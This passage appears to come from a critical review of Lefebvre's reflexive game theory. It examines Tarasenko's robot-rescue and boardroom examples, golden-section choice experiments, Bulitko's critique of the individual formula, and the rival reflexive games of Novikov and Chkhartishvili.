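Suppose the man in the crevasse (b) calls for help from his friend (a). If the robot gives the natural reply, "leave it to me", the method predicts that a will choose both actions, including the dangerous one. To stop him, the robot has to keep quiet or join b in urging him to attempt the rescue. Tarasenko gives the case in which both urge the rescue as an example of successful control. If b presses for both actions, the robot cannot stop a.

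The robot's own behavior is more reliable. Tarasenko checks all sixteen combinations of pressure from the two climbers, and the robot carries out the rescue in every one. However, its decision equation allows {β} in only four of them, and the safety filter overrides the equation in the other twelve. Most of the reliability therefore comes from a fixed rule that would work just as well without reflexive game theory.

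Both examples show that a programmer could turn the method into instructions for a machine. They provide no evidence of how children or climbers respond to robots, because Tarasenko invented the people, their relations and the pressures, and had no outcome to compare with the forecast.

### Decisions in several stages

The same limitation applies to the marketing example in *Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory*, in which a company director, c, is in conflict with three allied advisers, a, b and d. Tarasenko uses the example to model a decision that takes more than one meeting. The model adds to the theory the assumption that people at the second meeting press others toward whatever they chose at the first.

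At the first meeting, as already calculated, a and b support the moderate strategy, d may add the aggressive one to it, and the director is free to choose anything. At the second meeting, the bounds on each adviser's choice are c and {β} + c, where {β} is the moderate strategy. If the director presses for the moderate strategy, all three advisers choose it. If he presses for nothing, each chooses the moderate strategy or nothing. The director must now include the moderate strategy in his own choice, because all three advisers press him toward it. Tarasenko concludes that a person can use a preliminary meeting to win over opponents while keeping his own opinion. In this example, though, the director can no longer change his mind completely.

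A meeting can also change who takes part in the next one. Suppose the director wants to remove adviser d before the final decision. The only action is excluding d, so the alternatives are 1 (exclude him) and 0 (do nothing). Each adviser's choice must include whatever the director presses for. Tarasenko therefore finds that the director only has to raise the question for all the advisers, including d, to choose exclusion.

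The director gets his way here because he is the lone opponent of a united group, as the police were with the terrorist cell. Peace between the director and his advisers would not save d either. All four would then be allied and the group would be super-active, so every member, including d, would choose the exclusion even if nobody had proposed it.

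## What tests, calculations and rival theories show

The experiments that Lefebvre cited concern his individual model of a choice between a positive and a negative pole, not the group method.

### Experiments on choice between two poles

The main finding predates the formula. In the early 1970s, Adams-Webber and Benjafield asked people to describe their acquaintances using pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "strong" and "weak". On average, people chose the positive adjective 62% of the time. In 1976 the two psychologists suggested that the exact figure was the golden section, (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

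Lefebvre and Adams-Webber get this number from the formula by adding two assumptions. The world presses equally toward both poles (x1 = 1/2), and the pressure that the subject expects equals his own readiness (x2 = X1). The formula then becomes

X1 = (1 + x3)/(2 + x3)

For a Realist, whose intention matches his readiness, this gives X1² + X1 − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.618. Bulitko's *One Form of Successive Approximation Method and Choice Problem* cites an earlier derivation in which Lefebvre assumed that x1 and x2 both equal 1 − x3. This also gives 0.618, but the pressure of the world is 0.382 instead of 0.5. Nobody measured that pressure, so we can't tell from the 62% which assumptions are right.

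In *A Projective Test of the Golden Section Hypothesis*, Lee and Adams-Webber (1987) used cartoon characters to keep people's experience of one another from affecting the result. Twenty-four Canadian high school students rated themselves and ten characters, including Garfield and Fred Flintstone, on 12 pairs of adjectives.

| Share of judgments | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Character rated positively | 0.618 | 0.615 |
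| Character rated the same as oneself | 0.619 | 0.601 |
| Oneself rated positively | 0.719 | 0.830 |
| Character rated positively where the self-rating was negative | 0.516 | 0.541 |

The first result is very close, but several theories predict similar values. Benjafield and Green proposed that people keep their negative, positive and total judgments at three successive Fibonacci numbers, such as 5, 8 and 13, and 8/13 is 0.615. Another idea, from Berlyne's work on aesthetics, is that negative judgments stand out most when they make up about 37% of the total, which leaves 63% positive. Scores in earlier experiments had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.11. With 24 students, this gives a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02, which is too large to distinguish between these theories.

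Unlike the Fibonacci rule, Lefebvre's model makes the other three predictions in the table. The self-ratings were clearly above the model's prediction. Lee and Adams-Webber point out that this measure used only 12 judgments per student, but two earlier samples, at 0.742 and 0.767, were also above the prediction.

Lefebvre also reanalysed nine experiments in which researchers flashed a pattern for a few milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to remember it consciously. They then showed it beside a new pattern and asked people to choose. People chose the old pattern 60% to 66% of the time, which fits the golden section if the old pattern is the positive pole. But Lefebvre made that assumption after the results were published.

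The best evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers controlled participants' intentions. The equation above gives 2/3 if people intend to judge only positively (x3 = 1) and 1/2 if they intend to judge only negatively (x3 = 0). The observed frequencies were 0.67 and 0.5. In one of the experiments, participants acted out happy or unhappy moods. Adams-Webber, Lefebvre's co-author, worked on both, so replication by others would strengthen the evidence considerably.

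Lefebvre and Adams-Webber's explanation of an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley is less convincing. Participants tried to feel which key a partner's fingers were moving toward in answer to easy questions. The partner could not hear the questions, yet participants pressed the correct key 87% of the time. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber explain this as an automatic choice, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, but with those values the formula predicts 100%. They add that bored participants who start giving wrong answers have swapped their positive and negative poles. If the poles can swap whenever behaviour changes, the model can fit both right and wrong answers.

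None of this tests the group method, because the participants had no allies or opponents pressing them toward particular actions, and the results are frequencies, which the method does not predict. There is no known published comparison of its forecasts with a real group's decisions.

### How much the forecasts rule out

Even without such a comparison, we can calculate how easily the forecasts could fail. With two possible actions, two people can influence a third in 16 ways. The table shows how many of these lead to each kind of forecast. The counts are new calculations from the decision equations, not published results.

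| Group | Subject | One alternative | Two alternatives | Any of the four | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(b + c) | a | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| a(b + c) | b or c | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| ab + c | a or b | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| ab + c | c | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

In the first row, the single alternative is always {α, β}. If all the combinations were equally common, someone who picked an alternative at random would satisfy c's forecast in ab + c 77% of the time. The figure for a in a(b + c) is only 14%. A high success rate in a study made up mostly of people in c's position could therefore be very weak evidence for the theory.

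A forecast that allows several choices may still be useful if it rules out even one alternative. When someone really could go either way, naming a single choice would be false precision. The method can also predict that a person will fail to decide, which a theory that always names a best move cannot do. This is a bold prediction because any clear decision by that person would refute it.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the forecast. The quarrel between the head of department (a) and professor c, which moved the head from frustration to {β}, changes the forecast for him in 12 of the 16 combinations of pressure. In seven of those, he goes from being unable to decide to making a choice.

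The theory's predictions also depend on which actions the forecaster lists. If both professors urge the head to hire a lecturer and buy a microscope, he does both. If the forecaster then adds a third action that nobody wants, such as repainting the corridor, the head becomes frustrated, because his lower bound always includes every action on the list. Each professor must also repaint the corridor, because the head does not press for it.

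Who belongs to the group can also matter, depending on the timing. *Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory* ends with a meeting from which the director has excluded adviser d. By then, d's absence makes no difference, because the bounds for everyone else are the same as when he was present. If d had left before the first meeting, the director would have had to include the aggressive strategy in his choice instead of being free to choose anything.

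### Establishing the inputs before the event

A forecaster therefore needs a reliable way to establish the relations and influences before the group decides. *The Inverse Task* says the relations come from "group macroanalysis" but does not explain how two analysts would arrive at the same graph. The multistage model suggests a more practical source for the influences, namely the positions people reached at an earlier meeting, which an analyst could take from the minutes.

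This leaves the first meeting without a source for its matrix entries. It also fails for anyone whom the method leaves free to choose. In the marketing example, the director can come out of the first meeting with any of eight positions, so the forecaster doesn't know what to enter for him in the second matrix. People may also press each other privately in ways that their public positions don't show. The head of department, for example, urges different things on his two professors, which he would probably not do in front of both.

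In a fair test, two analysts would independently write down the graph, the matrix and the list of actions before the group meets. They would also have to define what 1 means and how long a delay must last to count as indecision. They could then compare the method with a simple rule, such as that people do whatever most of the others urge. For the department, the simple rule predicts that the head buys the microscope, while Lefebvre's method predicts that he can't decide.

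### Bulitko's objection to the individual model

Even if experiments confirmed the individual formula, they would not explain why it holds. Bulitko asks whether the formula is just a compact summary of certain data or describes a structure that governs behaviour. Bulitko finds Lefebvre's own justification appealing but not "entirely sound and bullet-proof", and thinks that solid grounds for the anthropic principle, the Principle of Freedom and linearity would be extremely hard to find.

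Linearity is the easiest assumption to examine. If every variable is either 0 or 1, Lefebvre's three axioms determine all eight cases without linearity, which only fills in the values between 0 and 1. Bulitko instead treats those values as averages over a population in which each person's variables are 0 or 1.

Suppose that everyone who finds a wallet intends to return it. Half of them expect the world to press them to return it but meet pressure to keep it, so they keep it. The other half expect pressure to keep it but meet pressure to return it, so they return it. Half the wallets come back, but the formula gives 0.75 when applied to the group's averages, x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1.

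The error arises because pressure and expectation vary together in this population. Bulitko proves that the formula holds for averages when the three variables vary independently. This condition matters for the experiments on the 62% figure because they pool judgments from many people. Bulitko hopes that correlations among the variables will explain why some results depart from the formula. Unless someone measures those correlations separately, though, a defender of the formula could use them to explain away almost any failed prediction.

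Bulitko's alternative derivation begins with a creature that ranks its possible states in two ways. Consulting its internal ranking uses no resources, while learning the external one, which reflects real consequences, uses many. The creature follows its internal ranking as far as that helps, then reverses direction, and repeats. Bulitko proves that a limited number of these steps can represent any external ranking if the internal ranking has no endless chains.

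For Lefebvre's model, the creature has one state each for present pressure, expected pressure and intention, and the external ranking only separates good from bad. After three steps, the creature stops in a state that gives the same choice as Lefebvre's formula in all eight cases. In a later version, Bulitko connects the process with Jean Piaget's view that logic develops from simpler actions such as combining and separating.

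This avoids cosmology and free will but needs an assumption about the order of the three states. Bulitko labels the present pressure of the world "past" and the expectation formed by experience "present", and admits that the opposite order may seem more natural. Deriving Lefebvre's formula requires Bulitko's order, so this assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the axioms it replaces.

### The reflexive games of Novikov and Chkhartishvili

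The people in Bulitko's population do not influence one another. The rival theory of Novikov and Chkhartishvili deals with interaction and keeps the payoffs of classical game theory. To use it, a forecaster must know who the players are, what each can do and what each gains from every combination of actions. The forecaster must also know the players' beliefs about any uncertain facts, their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on.

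For example, two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. If demand is high, a firm that enters earns 5 alone, or 2 if the other enters too. If demand is low, it earns 1 alone and loses 2 if both enter. Demand is in fact low and both firms know it, but each thinks the other believes it is high. A firm that believed demand was high would enter whatever its rival did. Each firm therefore expects the other to enter and stays out to avoid a loss, although either could have made a profit by entering alone.

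Novikov and Chkhartishvili call the imagined rivals "phantom agents". Their forecast is an informational equilibrium, in which every real and phantom agent takes the best action given its own beliefs. If the facts are common knowledge, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The firms' equilibrium is unstable because each firm is surprised that the other stayed out and may change its mind next time.

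They also model how people reason about one another's methods of deciding. A driver of rank 0 takes the road that was clear yesterday. A driver of rank 1 assumes everyone else will do that and takes the other road. Higher ranks continue the pattern.

Lefebvre's group method needs neither payoffs nor beliefs about beliefs, which helps when an analyst knows who is allied with whom but can't put numbers on what they want. However, all members share one graph and one folded expression, so the method can't represent a firm that is wrong about its rival. If entering is the only action, the two firms form a super-active group, and the method predicts that both enter, whether demand is high or low.

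In Lefebvre's theory, a missing solution means that the person choosing cannot decide, whereas in Novikov and Chkhartishvili's it means that the person trying to control the game cannot predict the outcome. Tarasenko's controller changes what people urge one another to do, while Novikov and Chkhartishvili's changes what people believe.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili credit Lefebvre with introducing the term "reflexive games" in 1965, but describe his work as qualitative discussion without a general concept of a solution. That description does not fit his group method, which has an exact rule for when a decision equation can be solved. It would be fair if they meant a solution for the whole group, because the method uses the pressures on each member to calculate that member's choice separately and does not require the choices to be good responses to one another.

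Lefebvre's contrast between optimal and real choices also applies to Novikov and Chkhartishvili's theory, because its players maximise their payoffs. But the two theorists acknowledge that people in experiments often depart from Nash equilibrium, and offer limited reasoning ability and incomplete knowledge as explanations.

### Whether games are a special case

In *Reflexive Change of the Manager's Objective Function*, a 2021 conference paper, Savelyev, Savchenko and colleagues side with Lefebvre. They object that the rival theory's infinite tree of beliefs makes it practically impossible to calculate the best strategy, and that no empirical studies of economic and political agents confirm the theory. The first objection is only partly fair, because the definition of informational equilibrium already requires a finite number of real and phantom agents. The second objection also applies to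 Lefebvre's method for predicting group decisions.

They also claim that game-theoretic models are a special case of "logical-reflexive" models, the family that includes Lefebvre's. In their view, games hold each player's goals fixed, while logical-reflexive models let goals change. They are thinking of managers, who may aim for income, growth or the support of allies depending on the culture around them.

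Savelyev and colleagues use the individual formula, with the manager's goals as the intention x3, the limits set by other people and resources as the pressure x1, and ideas about norms as x2. They then distinguish six levels of reflexive ability and argue that people can change their goals from the third level upward. They describe this change in words, without an equation for how one goal replaces another.

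Games would be a special case only if any game could be translated into the formula and give the same prediction. Savelyev and colleagues do not provide such a translation. It would be hard to find one for the two firms, because whether a firm should enter depends on sums of money and on what its rival will do, and the formula has no place for either. An analyst could solve the game first, enter the answer as x1 and set x2 to 1, and the formula would return x1 unchanged. But it would do the same for any yes-or-no prediction, including a wrong one, so this does not make game theory part of Lefebvre's model.

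The group method can't supply the translation either, because it gives the same forecast for every two-person game with the same list of actions, whether the players gain by cooperating or only at each other's expense. Savelyev and colleagues may still be right that people sometimes change their goals in ways a fixed payoff function leaves out. In Novikov and Chkhartishvili's games, new information can change which action a player prefers, but not the payoff function. A model of both kinds of change would need payoffs and a rule for how they change.
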